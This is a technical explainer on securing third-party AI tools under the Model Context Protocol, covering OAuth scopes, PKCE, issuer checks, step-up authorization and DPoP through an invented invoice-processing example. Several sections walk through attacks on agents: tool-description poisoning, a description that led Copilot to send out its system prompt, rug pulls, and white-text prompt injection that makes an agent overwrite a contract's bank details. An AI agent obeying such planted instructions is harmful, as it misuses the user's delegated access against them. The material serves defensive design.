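# Authentication scopes, egress policies and provenance signatures for third-party AI tools

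## What does an AI agent rely on when it uses a tool made by someone else?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Many of those actions use tools, which are functions that read a file, query a database or send a message. These tools can be written by someone other than the agent's developer. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a supplier publish a tool once for every compatible agent. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), security guidance from the US National Security Agency, treats MCP as the de facto standard for connecting agents to tools. Developers download MCP's main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to Model Context Protocol's (2026) announcement of the July 2026 revision.

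An agent that calls an outside tool sends data to code that the agent's developer did not write, then acts on what comes back. Three controls address the risks of doing this. Authentication scopes are permissions on a credential that limit what a call may access. Egress policies limit the network destinations that a tool may reach. Provenance signatures let the user's software check who published a tool or its description. Without these controls, the agent relies largely on the supplier's claims about the tool.

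In an invented example that later sections return to, a small firm's agent processes invoices. It uses a remote document server, docs.example, with two scopes, `files:read` and `files:write`. It also uses a package named invoice-reader, which the firm got from an outside supplier and runs on its own machine. To turn a scanned page into text, invoice-reader sends the PDF to a text-recognition service at ocr.example.

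### Hosts, models and tool servers

The host is the application that runs the model, holds its connections to tools and decides which calls go out. A code editor with an AI assistant can be a host. A tool server is a program that offers tools to a host over the Model Context Protocol (MCP). According to MCP's *Architecture* (2026), the host creates a separate client component for each server but enforces security policy and handles consent itself. The model never contacts a server. It reads text and produces text, including requests to call tools.

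What can go wrong with a tool server depends a good deal on whether it is local or remote. A local server runs on the user's machine. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) of message transports defines the standard arrangement, in which the host starts the server as a subprocess and exchanges lines of text with it through the server's standard input and output. A remote server runs on someone else's machine, and the host sends each message to it as an HTTP request.

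Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that local servers run with the same privileges as the client that starts them. Unless the host confines it, invoice-reader can therefore open any file that the user's account can open. The scopes at docs.example don't limit this access, because they govern requests to docs.example and not reads from the firm's own disk. Under the same guidance, a host that offers one-click installation must show the exact start-up command and get the user's approval, so the user knows which program will start but not what it will do.

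With a remote server, the main risk is to the user's data rather than the user's machine. The supplier's code cannot reach the user's disk directly, but the user cannot inspect it, and the supplier can replace it without anyone downloading anything. *MCP Tools*, a security analysis by Beretta, Carlock and Pease for the software company Elastic, makes much the same distinction. It also cites a finding from March 2025 that 43% of the public server implementations researchers tested had command-injection flaws, which let an attacker's input run as a system command. Even an honest supplier can therefore ship a dangerous package. The figure dates from the protocol's first months and may well have changed since.

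### One tool call, step by step

Suppose the user asks the agent for the total on March's invoice, and the host has already saved a copy of the PDF from docs.example. Under the July 2026 revision the exchange with invoice-reader goes like this:

1. The host sends a `tools/list` request. The server returns a descriptor for each tool it offers, along with a period during which the host may reuse the list.
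2. The host places the descriptors in the model's context, next to the user's request.
3. The model reads the descriptors, picks a tool and writes out its name and arguments.
4. The host decides whether the call may go ahead, and may ask the user first.
5. The host sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and the arguments.
6. The server runs its code and returns a result, which the host passes to the model. The model then answers the user or asks for another call.

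The exchange with docs.example follows the same pattern over HTTP, but the host also repeats the method and the tool's name in the HTTP headers, so that a gateway can route or refuse the call without reading its body. The server may also list different tools depending on the request's credential, so a caller without `files:write` might never see the tool that writes files.

Earlier revisions of the protocol used a handshake to open a session. The July revision removed both the handshake and the session, so each request is now independent and includes its own protocol version and client capabilities. If a server has to store something between calls, such as a half-finished upload, it gives the model an identifier to send back as an ordinary argument.

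Step 4 is the user's main chance to intervene. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification page for this exchange, recommends that a person be able to refuse any call and that the host show the arguments before sending them. It requires neither, so a host that approves every call automatically still conforms. Beretta and colleagues observe that users of agents now often accept tool calls wholesale.

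MCP also covers only the messages between host and server. When invoice-reader uploads the PDF to ocr.example, it opens an ordinary network connection of its own. The host handles only the file path it sends and the total it receives.

### What the supplier merely asserts

The descriptor for the invented package might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "read_invoice",
  "title": "Invoice reader",
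  "description": "Extract the supplier, date and total from a PDF invoice",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "path": { "type": "string", "description": "Path of the PDF file" }
    },
    "required": ["path"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true }
}
```

The supplier wrote every line of this descriptor. The host can use the input schema to check that a call has the right form, here an object with one text field named `path`, but not to learn what the code does with the file. The description is a claim in plain language, and nothing in the protocol ensures that it matches what the program does. The descriptor is valid even though it doesn't mention ocr.example.

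Annotations are optional statements about a tool's behaviour. The protocol defines four yes-or-no hints, which Model Context Protocol (2026) reviewed in a March post on its blog:

| Hint | What "true" claims | Value to assume if the hint is missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy, not just add | true |
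| `idempotentHint` | The client can safely repeat the same call | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool interacts with outside entities | true |

The defaults are sensibly set for the worst case, but a supplier can override them with a single word. A server can declare `readOnlyHint: true` and still delete the user's files. Even a true hint doesn't rule out disclosure of data. Uploading a copy of an invoice to ocr.example changes nothing on the firm's machine, so a tool that sends the firm's documents to another company can accurately be described as "read-only".

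During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it cannot trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, thought clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers entirely. The compromise was to label all annotations as hints and require clients to treat them as untrusted unless the server is trusted. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for the official C# kit, states more strictly that clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers. Under either wording, the host needs a reason from outside the descriptor to trust the supplier before it can rely on the hints. In practice, according to the March post, most clients treat installation as the sign of trust and draw no further distinctions.

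Software also should not rely on a server's stated identity for security decisions. A server should attach its name and version to each result, but Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) of the base protocol states that the sender reports these details itself and that the protocol does not verify them.

The description deserves more suspicion than the hints, because the model reads it when choosing what to do. Beretta and colleagues built a code-formatting tool with an extra parameter named `context`, and wrote in the description that it should contain the whole conversation to ensure correct formatting. When they tested the tool with GitHub Copilot, the model filled the parameter with details of the user's workspace and operating system, part of its system prompt and a list of its other tools. MCP's architecture is meant to keep the full conversation with the host, but it did not prevent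 this, because the model itself sent the information to the server as an argument.

### How attackers exploit that reliance

In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that the model reads as data, such as a web page, an email or a PDF. This works because language models follow instructions in what they read and cannot reliably tell the user's from an attacker's. For example, an invoice on docs.example could contain an instruction to fetch other files, written in white text on a white background.

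Tool poisoning puts malicious instructions inside a tool descriptor. Hosts commonly load every descriptor at the start of a session, so a poisoned tool can influence the model even if the model never calls it. Beretta and colleagues give the example of a daily quotation tool whose description includes an instruction to add a hidden 0.5% fee whenever the model uses a separate payments tool.

*Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3.5 with pairs of harmless and manipulated tool descriptors. The changes were slight. For instance, "Search public data" gained a clause about prioritising detailed user-related information. Without added defences, the models made unsafe calls in up to 36% of trials, depending on the configuration. This is a high rate for edits that a person skimming the list would probably miss,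 but it can't be taken as the rate in deployed systems because the test used synthetic descriptors and tools the researchers built themselves.

In a rug pull, the supplier changes a tool or its descriptor after the user has approved it. The NSA guidance notes that a server the user already trusts can often gain new capabilities or data access without a new request for consent. It also describes a demonstration in which a malicious server showed a harmless description at installation and switched to a hostile one after its second use. The new text got the agent to expose WhatsApp messages through a different server that the user had good reason to trust.

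A name collision, or shadowing, occurs when two servers offer tools with the same or similar names and a call goes to the wrong one. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not require tool names to be unique across servers. Its specification recommends that hosts tell such tools apart, for example with a prefix for each server, and cautions against using the server's self-reported name for this. Jamshidi and colleagues instead use "shadowing" to mean a malicious descriptor that influences how the model interprets other tools, which this report classes as tool poisoning.

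A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone else's purposes. If the white text in the invoice causes the agent to overwrite a contract on docs.example, the server carries out the request because the agent's credential is valid and includes `files:write`. MCP's security guidance mostly uses the term for a narrower case, in which an attacker exploits a proxy server's shared identity to skip the user's consent screen.

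### Three questions that a TLS certificate leaves open

A host that wants to rely on more than the supplier's word has to settle three things about the tool. Authentication scopes set what it may access, egress policies set where it may send data, and provenance signatures let the host check who supplied it.

When the host connects to docs.example over TLS, the encryption standard behind "https" addresses, the server presents a certificate that binds the domain name to a cryptographic key, and proves that it holds the matching private key. This confirms that the host has reached whoever controls docs.example, and TLS prevents anyone on the way from reading or altering the traffic. Without that protection, an eavesdropper could steal the agent's credential.

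TLS lets an agent verify only its connection to a server. As *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) points out, a valid certificate for evil.example is still a valid certificate. Metere's company makes a product for vetting tool servers, so he has an interest in this gap, but his point depends only on what TLS does. The certificate carries no permissions, so it is identical whether the agent may read one folder or delete them all. TLS also protects data only until it reaches a server such as docs.example, which can then forward it anywhere.

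A certificate comes closest to answering the question of who supplied the tool, because it identifies a domain. It does not identify who wrote the tool behind that domain, or show that today's descriptor is the one the user approved last month. A certificate helps even less with invoice-reader, because the host communicates with the package through a local pipe that uses no certificate. If the firm downloaded the package over TLS, the certificate identified the download site, not the author. When invoice-reader connects to ocr.example, a valid certificate confirms that the invoices have reached ocr.example, but not that the firm agreed to send them there.

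## How does an authentication scope limit what a tool can access?

The phrase "authentication scope" is common but slightly wrong, because scopes are part of authorization. OAuth, the standard that MCP uses for permissions, separates authentication (establishing who someone is) from authorization (determining what they may do). When an employee of the invoice-processing firm logs in to docs.example, the login establishes who they are. The scopes on the access token determine whether the agent may read files, write them or both, so two agents working for the same employee can have different permissions.

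A scope such as `files:read` is a text label. It limits access because docs.example checks the token for the labels that the requested tool needs, and refuses the call if one is missing. The operator of docs.example decides what each label covers, which could be one folder or every file in the firm's account. The check constrains the agent and anyone who steals its token, but not the operator, who controls the code that does the checking.

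### Who does what in OAuth

OAuth has four roles, and the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) maps the parts of an MCP connection onto them. The resource owner is usually the user, whose files need protecting. The client is the part of the host that connects to one tool server. The resource server is the tool server, which holds the protected files and checks tokens. The authorization server issues those tokens, normally after showing the user a login page and a consent page. It may belong to the tool server's operator or to another company. In the running example, auth.example issues the tokens for docs.example.

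Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, stresses that the client is not the resource owner. In an ordinary app the two are easy to confuse, because the person who clicks "Approve" also directs what the app does next. An agent may make hundreds of calls after that click, including some the user didn't anticipate. It makes all of them with authority the user delegated to it, and OAuth requires the user's consent only at the start.

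### Finding the right authorization server

Suppose the host has never connected to docs.example. The client sends its first request without a token, and the server refuses it with status 401, the HTTP code for missing or invalid credentials. The refusal includes a header that tells the client what to do next. This one follows the example in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026):

```http
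HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer scope="files:read",
    resource_metadata="(address of a metadata file on docs.example)"
```

The `scope` value lists the permissions the request needs. The other value points to the server's protected resource metadata, a JSON file that lists the authorization servers whose tokens docs.example accepts. If the header gives no address, the client looks for the file at two standard locations on the same site.

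The client should request only the scopes in the challenge. If the challenge lists none, the client should request everything under `scopes_supported` in the metadata file, and if that list is missing too, it should leave the scope out of its request. Requesting every listed scope works against least privilege, the principle of granting only the access that a task needs. If docs.example listed `files:write` in its metadata but sent no scope in its challenge, a client that only needed to read an invoice would also request write access.

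In the previous revision, Model Context Protocol (2025) justified the fallback by stating that general-purpose clients rarely know enough about a service to choose among its scopes, so the authorization server and the user could decide during consent. The July revision drops that argument but keeps the fallback. Both revisions describe `scopes_supported` as the minimal set for basic functions, so how much access the fallback gives depends on whether the server's operator keeps the list short.

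Next, the client fetches a second metadata file from auth.example. This file lists the addresses for requesting consent and tokens, and the security features that the authorization server supports. The client looks for it first in the location defined by OAuth, then in the one defined by OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth. The file also has an `issuer` value that identifies the authorization server. The client must reject the file if this value differs from the identifier it used to find the file. In the example from Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026), a file fetched from attacker.example lists honest.example as its issuer, so the client must discard it.

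With discovery, neither the user nor the model has to guess where to log in, so an attacker has one fewer chance to suggest a false login page. But discovery doesn't verify that the tool server is honest, so a malicious server can name an authorization server that its own operator controls. Several of the later checks exist because of this.

### Identifying the client

The client also needs an identifier that auth.example will accept. In older OAuth deployments, an administrator registered each application by hand. MCP still allows this, and a client that already has such an identifier should use it. But most hosts and tool servers have no prior relationship, and nobody can register every host with every authorization server in advance.

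For these cases, Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) lists Client ID Metadata Documents as the preferred method. The developer of the host publishes a small JSON file at an HTTPS address, such as host.example/client.json, and that address becomes the client's identifier. The file must contain at least the identifier, the client's name and its redirect addresses, where the authorization server may send the user's browser after consent. When auth.example receives the identifier, it fetches the file and checks that the identifier inside matches the address exactly and that the file lists the redirect address given in the request.

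Those checks stop an attacker from using a well-known host's identifier and having auth.example send the result to the attacker's website. They are weaker for desktop programs, which usually receive the browser's response at `localhost`, the address of the user's own machine. A malicious program on that machine can present the same identifier and listen at the same address. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) acknowledges that the documents alone cannot prevent this. Authorization servers must show the user the redirect address's hostname, and should add a warning if a client uses only `localhost`.

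The arrangement also exposes the authorization server to server-side request forgery, because the server has to fetch an address supplied by a stranger. An attacker could supply the address of a private administration page on auth.example's internal network and use the server to reach it.

MCP previously relied on Dynamic Client Registration, in which a client posts its details to the authorization server and receives a new identifier, but the July revision deprecates it. According to Model Context Protocol's post on client registration, each new connection between a user's client and a server could create another registration, so the authorization server's database grows without limit. The post also cites the risk of one client impersonating another. Clients may still use the old method with authorization servers that don't support metadata documents, and the deprecation policy in Model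 Context Protocol's *Key Changes* keeps that method in the specification for at least twelve months.

The replacement is not yet a finished standard. Parecki and Smith (2026) published a new draft of *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* on 6 July 2026, but the MCP revision released three weeks later still refers to draft 00, which is two versions older.

A client with credentials from manual registration or Dynamic Client Registration must store them under the issuer that gave them out. Under the July revision, it may not reuse them with another authorization server. Otherwise, if someone compromised docs.example and changed its metadata to name a different authorization server, the client might send its old secret to the attacker.

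### Asking the user

The client now opens the user's browser at auth.example. The address includes these values, among others:

```text
scope=files%3Aread
resource=https%3A%2F%2Fdocs.example
code_challenge=(hash of a secret)
code_challenge_method=S256
state=(random value)
```

The two code-challenge values belong to a method called PKCE, short for Proof Key for Code Exchange. After the user consents, auth.example doesn't send the token through the browser. It sends a short-lived authorization code, which the client then exchanges for a token over a direct connection. Another program on the user's machine might intercept the code on its way through the browser. PKCE makes the stolen code useless by tying it to a secret that only the client has:

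1. The client generates a random secret, the verifier.
2. It hashes the verifier with the SHA-256 function and sends only the hash, the challenge, with the consent request.
3. When it redeems the code, it sends the verifier over the direct connection.
4. The authorization server hashes the verifier and issues a token only if the result equals the challenge.

An attacker with the authorization code and the challenge still can't work out the verifier, because SHA-256 is impractical to reverse for a long random input. PKCE matters most for desktop hosts, because everyone who installs one gets a copy of the program, so its developer can't hide a permanent password inside. A client must stop if the authorization server's metadata doesn't list support for PKCE, so an attacker or a careless operator can't leave it out unnoticed.

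The `resource` value names the tool server that the client wants a token for. The client must send it both in the consent request and when it exchanges the authorization code for the token, even if the authorization server does not advertise support for it. The random `state` value lets the client match the browser's response to its own request and discard responses to requests that someone else started.

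At auth.example, the user logs in and sees a page that names the client and asks for approval. If the user agrees, auth.example redirects the browser to the client with the code. It must check that the redirect address exactly matches the registered one. A looser check might let an attacker alter the address so that auth.example sends the user to a phishing site.

### Checking who sent the code

The client isn't yet ready to redeem the code, because it has to confirm which authorization server sent it. The danger is a mix-up attack, in which an attacker runs one of the authorization servers that the client uses and receives a code from an honest one. Suppose the firm adds calendar.example, a malicious tool server:

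1. The metadata at calendar.example names an authorization server that the attacker runs.
2. The client opens the browser at the attacker's server, which redirects it to auth.example with a request for access to docs.example.
3. The user sees a genuine page from auth.example and approves.
4. auth.example sends a code to the client's usual redirect address.
5. The client has the attacker's server on record for this attempt, so it sends the code there to redeem it.

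PKCE doesn't prevent this attack. The attacker can pass the client's challenge to auth.example in step 2, and in step 5 the client sends the matching verifier along with the code. Metadata documents may make step 2 easier, because the same client identifier is valid at every authorization server that accepts such documents.

The defence is a parameter named `iss`, in which auth.example identifies itself when it returns the code. Before opening the browser, the client records the issuer it expects, which in this example is the attacker's. It then finds auth.example in the response and discards the code. If the attacker's metadata could claim auth.example as its issuer, the two values would match and the client would not detect the attack, so it must reject such metadata during discovery.

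The client compares the two values character by character, without first normalizing capitalization or trailing slashes. If they differ, the client must not even display the error message in the response, because an attacker might have written it.

Protection still depends on the authorization server. If the server's metadata states that it sends `iss` and the response omits it, the client must reject the response. If the metadata doesn't state this and `iss` is missing, the client proceeds without the check. The July revision only recommends that authorization servers send `iss`, though its maintainers expect to require it later. According to Model Context Protocol's announcement of the release candidate, mix-up attacks are more common in MCP than in other uses of OAuth because a single MCP client typically uses many servers. A photo-printing website might use one or two authorization servers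 that its developer chose, while an MCP host may add a new one whenever the user installs a tool.

### Keeping a token at one server

After the exchange, the client holds an access token and can repeat its original request. It includes the token in a header on every HTTP request to docs.example. It must not put the token in the web address, where server logs could capture it. Anyone who holds a bearer token like this one can use it, so authorization servers should issue tokens that expire quickly.

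Many authorization servers also issue a refresh token, which the client can exchange for a new access token without involving the user. A refresh token usually lasts longer than an access token, so its theft does more damage. For clients that cannot keep a permanent secret, the authorization server must replace the refresh token each time the client uses it.

Before it runs a tool, docs.example has to confirm that auth.example issued the token specifically for docs.example. This audience check enforces the restriction requested through the `resource` parameter. Suppose the firm also uses notes.example, another tool server that accepts tokens from auth.example. The operator of notes.example receives the firm's token with each request and could present it to docs.example. Scopes alone might not prevent this, because both servers could use the label `files:read`. With the audience check, docs.example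 rejects the token because it was issued for notes.example. Dissanayaka, who works on identity systems for agents at the software company WSO2, calls confusion over a token's audience the most common exploit in production. She gives no count, so this is best read as a practitioner's judgement.

The client must send the `resource` value, but the authorization server may not support it and could then issue a token that names no particular server. In that case, MCP requires the tool server to reject the token unless it can confirm in some way that the token is meant for it. If docs.example enforces this rule strictly, it would refuse every token from such an authorization server; if it doesn't, it would accept tokens that other servers can replay.

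The audience rule also explains why a tool server must never pass on the token it receives. Suppose docs.example keeps its files with another company, storage.example. The client's token names docs.example as its audience, so storage.example could accept it only by skipping its audience check. Without that check, storage.example would also accept tokens issued for other services, and any server that handled a user's token could use it there. So docs.example must act as a client itself and get a separate token for storage.example. If someone steals the user's token from docs.example, storage.example will refuse it.

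Model Context Protocol warns about a related confused deputy attack that exploits the user's consent instead of the token. It targets a proxy that gives many MCP clients access to one outside service under a single client identifier. Once a user has approved the proxy, the outside service may store the approval in a browser cookie and skip its consent page next time. An attacker can then register a new client with the proxy and send the user a link. When the user opens it, the outside service recognises the proxy and the cookie, skips the consent page, and issues an authorization code that ends up with the attacker's client. The proxy must therefore ask for the user's consent to each newly registered client before it forwards the request.

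### Getting more access during a task

Suppose the agent has read the March invoice with a token for `files:read`, and the user asks it to save a corrected copy. The client sends the write call. This time docs.example answers with status 403, meaning that the token is valid but insufficient:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
    scope="files:write"
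```

The client then starts step-up authorization. It sends the user back to auth.example with a request for a broader scope and repeats the call with the new token. A refresh token can't replace this step, because OAuth lets a client use one only to renew permissions the user has already granted.

What the client should request is less obvious than it looks. The header names only `files:write`, since that is all the write call needs. If the client requests exactly that, the new token replaces the old one and the agent can no longer read. The table compares this with requesting the union, which means every scope in either set:

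| Event | Client requests only the new scope | Client requests the union |
|---|---|---|
| Scopes before the write | `files:read` | `files:read` |
| Scopes after the step-up | `files:write` | `files:read`, `files:write` |
| The agent reads another invoice | Refused, so the client requests `files:read` alone | Succeeds |
| The agent saves another copy | Refused, so the client requests `files:write` alone | Succeeds |

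A client that replaces its existing scopes when it requests new ones sends the user to a consent page each time the agent switches between reading and writing. If one operation requires both and the client retries automatically, the operation may never finish.

This happened to developers at WunderGraph, whose product Cosmo exposes a company's data to agents through MCP. Soormally describes a test in *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* that used the example client from MCP's official TypeScript kit. The client connected with `employees:read` and successfully called a tool that lists employees. It then called a tool that updates an employee's mood, which required `employees:write`, and the browser kept opening for a new authorization. A line in the kit overwrote the stored scope instead of adding to it, so each new token lacked the scope that the next request needed.

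The kit was not clearly at fault, because the November 2025 revision recommended that servers repeat the client's existing scopes in the challenge. Replacing the old list with the new one would have worked with a server that did so. WunderGraph's server listed only the scope that the operation needed, as the underlying OAuth standard for bearer tokens recommends. MCP's security guidance also favoured precise challenges. A server that followed that guidance could therefore fail with a client that relied on the revision's recommendation.

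Soormally allows that the November advice may have aimed to keep clients simple, but he argues that it gave servers work that belongs to clients. To repeat existing scopes, a server must inspect the client's current token, and its challenge then lists scopes the client already has as well as those the operation needs. The server has the requirements for each operation, and the client has a record of the scopes it has collected. He proposes that servers list only the scopes for the current operation and that clients add these to the ones they already have. WunderGraph sells the product in question, but the fault he describes follows from the published rules and code, whatever the product's merits.

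The July 2026 revision adopts the same division of work. Servers should list all the scopes that the current operation needs in a single challenge, and they need not repeat what they granted earlier. The client combines the two sets:

$$S_{\text{request}} = S_{\text{previously requested}} \cup S_{\text{challenge}}$$

The client should also limit its retries. After a few failed attempts, it must treat the refusal as permanent, so even a badly matched client and server should not keep opening the browser.

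The new text is slightly ambiguous about which scopes belong in the union. Its step-by-step instructions use the scopes that the client previously requested, but another passage refers to scopes previously granted. The two sets differ if the user has refused a scope. A client that follows the instructions literally would request the refused scope again at the next step-up, and a tired user might well approve it.

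A union also only grows, so by the end of a long task the agent may have every permission that any part of the task required. In *feat(server): OAuth scope challenge support (step-up auth)*, SamMorrowDrums (2026) asked what should happen when a token becomes invalid and the client has to start again with no refresh token. The proposal behind the July rule did not address this. One proposed change to the Python kit drops the accumulated scopes at that point, as a natural moment to return to fewer permissions. SamMorrowDrums wanted the specification to define the behavior before the kits diverge further.

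### How a server checks each call

The same proposal shows how a developer might list the scopes a tool requires when registering it. The server's software compares this list with the token before the tool runs. The check must happen then because the server sends the HTTP status before the tool's code starts and cannot return a 403 after that. The list stays on the server, so the tool's descriptor does not change.

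Even this simple comparison is easy to get wrong. The proposal's first version accepted a token with any one of the required scopes, so a tool that needed two permissions would have run with one. A reviewer spotted this, and the revised version requires every scope.

Checking scopes is harder when one scope includes another. On a code-hosting service, `repo` may include everything that `repo:read` allows, and MCP requires servers to take such hierarchies into account. The proposal lets a developer list alternative scopes, any of which is enough. But if a tool needs both `repo:read` and `user:read`, and the developer lists `repo` as an alternative alongside them, a token with only `user:read` passes even though it lacks repository access. SamMorrowDrums acknowledged that such mixed cases could let a call through without a challenge, and suggested that developers should always be able to write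 their own test.

Support for step-up was still uneven in the months before the July revision. koic (2026) merged step-up into the official Ruby kit in June. SamMorrowDrums expected GitHub's tool server to keep repeating existing scopes at least until the code editor VS Code combined scopes itself. A user of Cursor, another code editor, reported in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* that Cursor showed the scope error but gave no way to approve more access during the session. The user apparently had to log out and start the consent process again. An operator in that situation has a practical reason to request broad scopes at the first login, which undoes much of the benefit of narrow ones.

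### How MCP's rules developed

The first revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) had no rules on authorization. The March 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025) added rules based on OAuth 2.1, with a worked example that assumed the tool server also issued the tokens. Later revisions separated the token issuer from the tool server and closed gaps that appeared as developers built clients.

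| MCP revision | Main changes to authorization |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | None defined |
| 26 March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 flow with PKCE |
| 18 June 2025 | Protected resource metadata and the `resource` parameter become mandatory |
| 25 November 2025 | Client ID Metadata Documents; step-up authorization; the metadata address in the 401 header becomes optional |
| 28 July 2026 | Issuer check on responses; stored credentials tied to one issuer; clients combine scopes; Dynamic Client Registration deprecated |

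Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* describes the changes of June 2025 and July 2026 as a single trend towards less trust by default and more explicit binding. That seems right for tokens and responses. The scope rules, however, have changed mainly to make narrow permissions workable, and each operator still decides how narrow a scope is.

### Where scopes do not apply

Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes authorization optional, so a tool server can conform to it without any. If docs.example accepted every request, there would be no token and no scope to check. A server that supports authorization over HTTP "should" follow the flow described above, which in specification language means that a developer may depart from it for a good reason. Once a server adopts the flow, many of its parts are strict requirements.

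The flow does not apply to local servers that use standard input and output, which should take their credentials from their environment instead. The credentials are often stored in environment variables, which are named values that the operating system gives to a program when it starts. The firm might store invoice-reader's key for ocr.example in one.

MCP places no limits on that key. If ocr.example offers keys with narrow permissions, the firm can choose one, but the host has no standard way to request such a key, check its audience or raise its permissions during a task. If the key gives full control of the firm's account, invoice-reader has full control too. No consent page appears when the program first uses the key, and the key may remain valid until someone at the firm replaces it.

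## Why can a correctly scoped agent still misuse its access?

A scope check does not depend on what the user asked the agent to do. Suppose the firm's agent holds a token with `files:read` and `files:write` because the user wants it to read the March invoice and save a corrected copy. If `files:write` covers the firm's whole account, the same token lets the agent overwrite every supplier contract, and docs.example would be enforcing its scopes correctly by allowing it.

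Dissanayaka notes that OAuth can establish that a grant is valid, but not that the agent should have used it. Several OAuth extensions, including Rich Authorization Requests, Token Exchange and DPoP, can narrow this gap. *MCP* (2026), an article from WorkOS, which sells login services, lists the standards behind MCP's authorization rules, and none of these three is among them. A firm can therefore use them only where its host, authorization server and tool server all support them.

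### How a hidden instruction uses a valid token

An attacker doesn't need to steal the token to exploit its breadth. Suppose a supplier's invoice contains white text on a white background:

1. The user asks the agent to correct the total on the invoice.
2. The agent reads the invoice through docs.example. The white text tells it to replace the bank details in another supplier's contract.
3. The model treats this as part of its task and writes a call to the file-saving tool, with the contract's path and the attacker's account number.
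4. The host attaches the firm's token and sends the call.
5. docs.example confirms that auth.example issued the token for docs.example, that it has not expired and that it includes `files:write`. It then overwrites the contract.

The agent has become a confused deputy. Its token correctly passes every check in step 5, because those checks only catch tokens that are forged, misdirected or insufficient. docs.example receives the path and the new contents, but not the user's request or the white text, so it has little basis for distinguishing this call from a correction the user wanted. A person who reviewed the call's arguments before step 4 might notice the contract's path.

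A narrower token would help, though perhaps only briefly. If the agent had only `files:read`, docs.example would reject the call and the client would start step-up authorization, which would ask the user for write access. The task does require writing, and the authorization page would show the client and the scope but not the contract, so the user could easily approve.

### Asking for one action instead of a class of actions

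Rich Authorization Requests let a client describe the permission it wants in a structured form. For the corrected invoice, the client might send auth.example this value, in a field named `authorization_details`:

```json
[{
  "type": "document_change",
  "actions": ["create"],
  "identifier": "invoices/march-corrected.pdf"
}]
```

auth.example can show the user the file and the action, then attach the same details to the token. docs.example compares them with each call. The call to overwrite the contract would fail, because it names a different file and a different action.

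This precision takes work to set up. The standard provides a common format, but the operator has to define types such as `document_change`, and auth.example and docs.example must interpret them in the same way. A general-purpose host that has never connected to docs.example would lack the information to fill in the fields. The client must also specify the file when it requests permission, but an agent often identifies the file it needs only as it works. For a batch of 200 invoices, the firm would have to choose between 200 separate permissions and one for the whole folder, and the folder-wide permission would bring back part of the original problem.

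The result also depends on who fills in the request. If the model drafts it after reading the white text, the request may precisely describe the attacker's action. The host would do better to set the details from the user's own words before the agent opens any outside document. *ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests a design that issues a separate short-lived permission for each protected call, but it excludes prompt injection and relies on the host to set the limits correctly. In its local simulation, the time within which 95% of normal calls finished rose by 25.7%. That increase includes time for checks on the server's software, so the narrow permissions are not its only cause.

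### Consent that outlasts the task

A user might approve access at 9:00, and at 16:00 the agent could still be working through the year's invoices and changing files under that approval. WorkOS points out that an agent's connection can persist for days. A job that pauses in the evening may resume the next morning using the previous day's login.

Short token lifetimes protect against stolen tokens more than against misuse by the agent. If auth.example issues ten-minute access tokens, a thief who copies one can use it for ten minutes at most. But the host can renew the agent's token about forty times between 9:00 and 16:00 without involving the user, so the agent keeps its access all day. To limit the agent too, auth.example would have to let the refresh token expire and send the user back to the consent page. A one-hour limit would mean about eight approvals in a working day, and an overnight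 job would stop after the first hour.

DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, deals more directly with theft by tying a token to a key that the client holds:

1. The client creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private one.
2. When it requests a token, it signs a short proof with the private key. auth.example puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token.
3. For each call, the client signs a new proof that includes the HTTP method, the address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token.
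4. docs.example checks the signature and confirms that the key matches the fingerprint.

Someone who has only the token cannot produce the proof that DPoP requires. eSecurity Planet's *Claude Code MCP Attack Enables Persistent Token Theft* describes a case where this might matter. Researchers altered a configuration file used by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so that its MCP traffic passed through a proxy that collected OAuth tokens. The sessions could still look legitimate in the services' audit logs. With DPoP, the client would have signed proofs for the proxy's address, and a service that checked them would have rejected them.

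DPoP requires an extra signature and check on every call, plus safe storage for the key. It also wouldn't block a call triggered by the white text in the invoice, because the host would sign the attacker's call with the genuine key. The proof doesn't distinguish one tool from another either. It covers the HTTP method and address but not the body of the request, and MCP uses the same method and address for its HTTP messages to a server. Proofs for reading an invoice and overwriting a contract therefore contain the same method and address.

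### Why step-up does not show that a person is present

An MCP client starts step-up authorization, which often sends the user back to a browser, only when the token lacks a scope. It therefore doesn't ensure that anyone is watching when the agent uses a scope it already has. If the agent gets `files:write` at 9:00 and overwrites a contract at 16:00, docs.example has no missing scope to report, so no browser opens.

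Even when step-up runs, the user may not have to do anything. The browser might already be logged in to auth.example, and a stored approval might cover the request. Cloudflare's *Securing MCP servers*, a guide to its OAuth software, includes a function that checks whether the user has already approved the same client, redirect address and scopes. A server that uses this to skip its consent page could issue the token while the user is away.

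A separate OAuth standard covers step-up authentication, in which a server asks for a newer or stronger login. The names are confusingly close, so WorkOS sets the two procedures side by side:

| | MCP step-up authorization | OAuth step-up authentication |
|---|---|---|
| Question | May this client do this? | Did the user log in recently and securely enough? |
| Refusal | 403, `insufficient_scope` | 401, `insufficient_user_authentication` |
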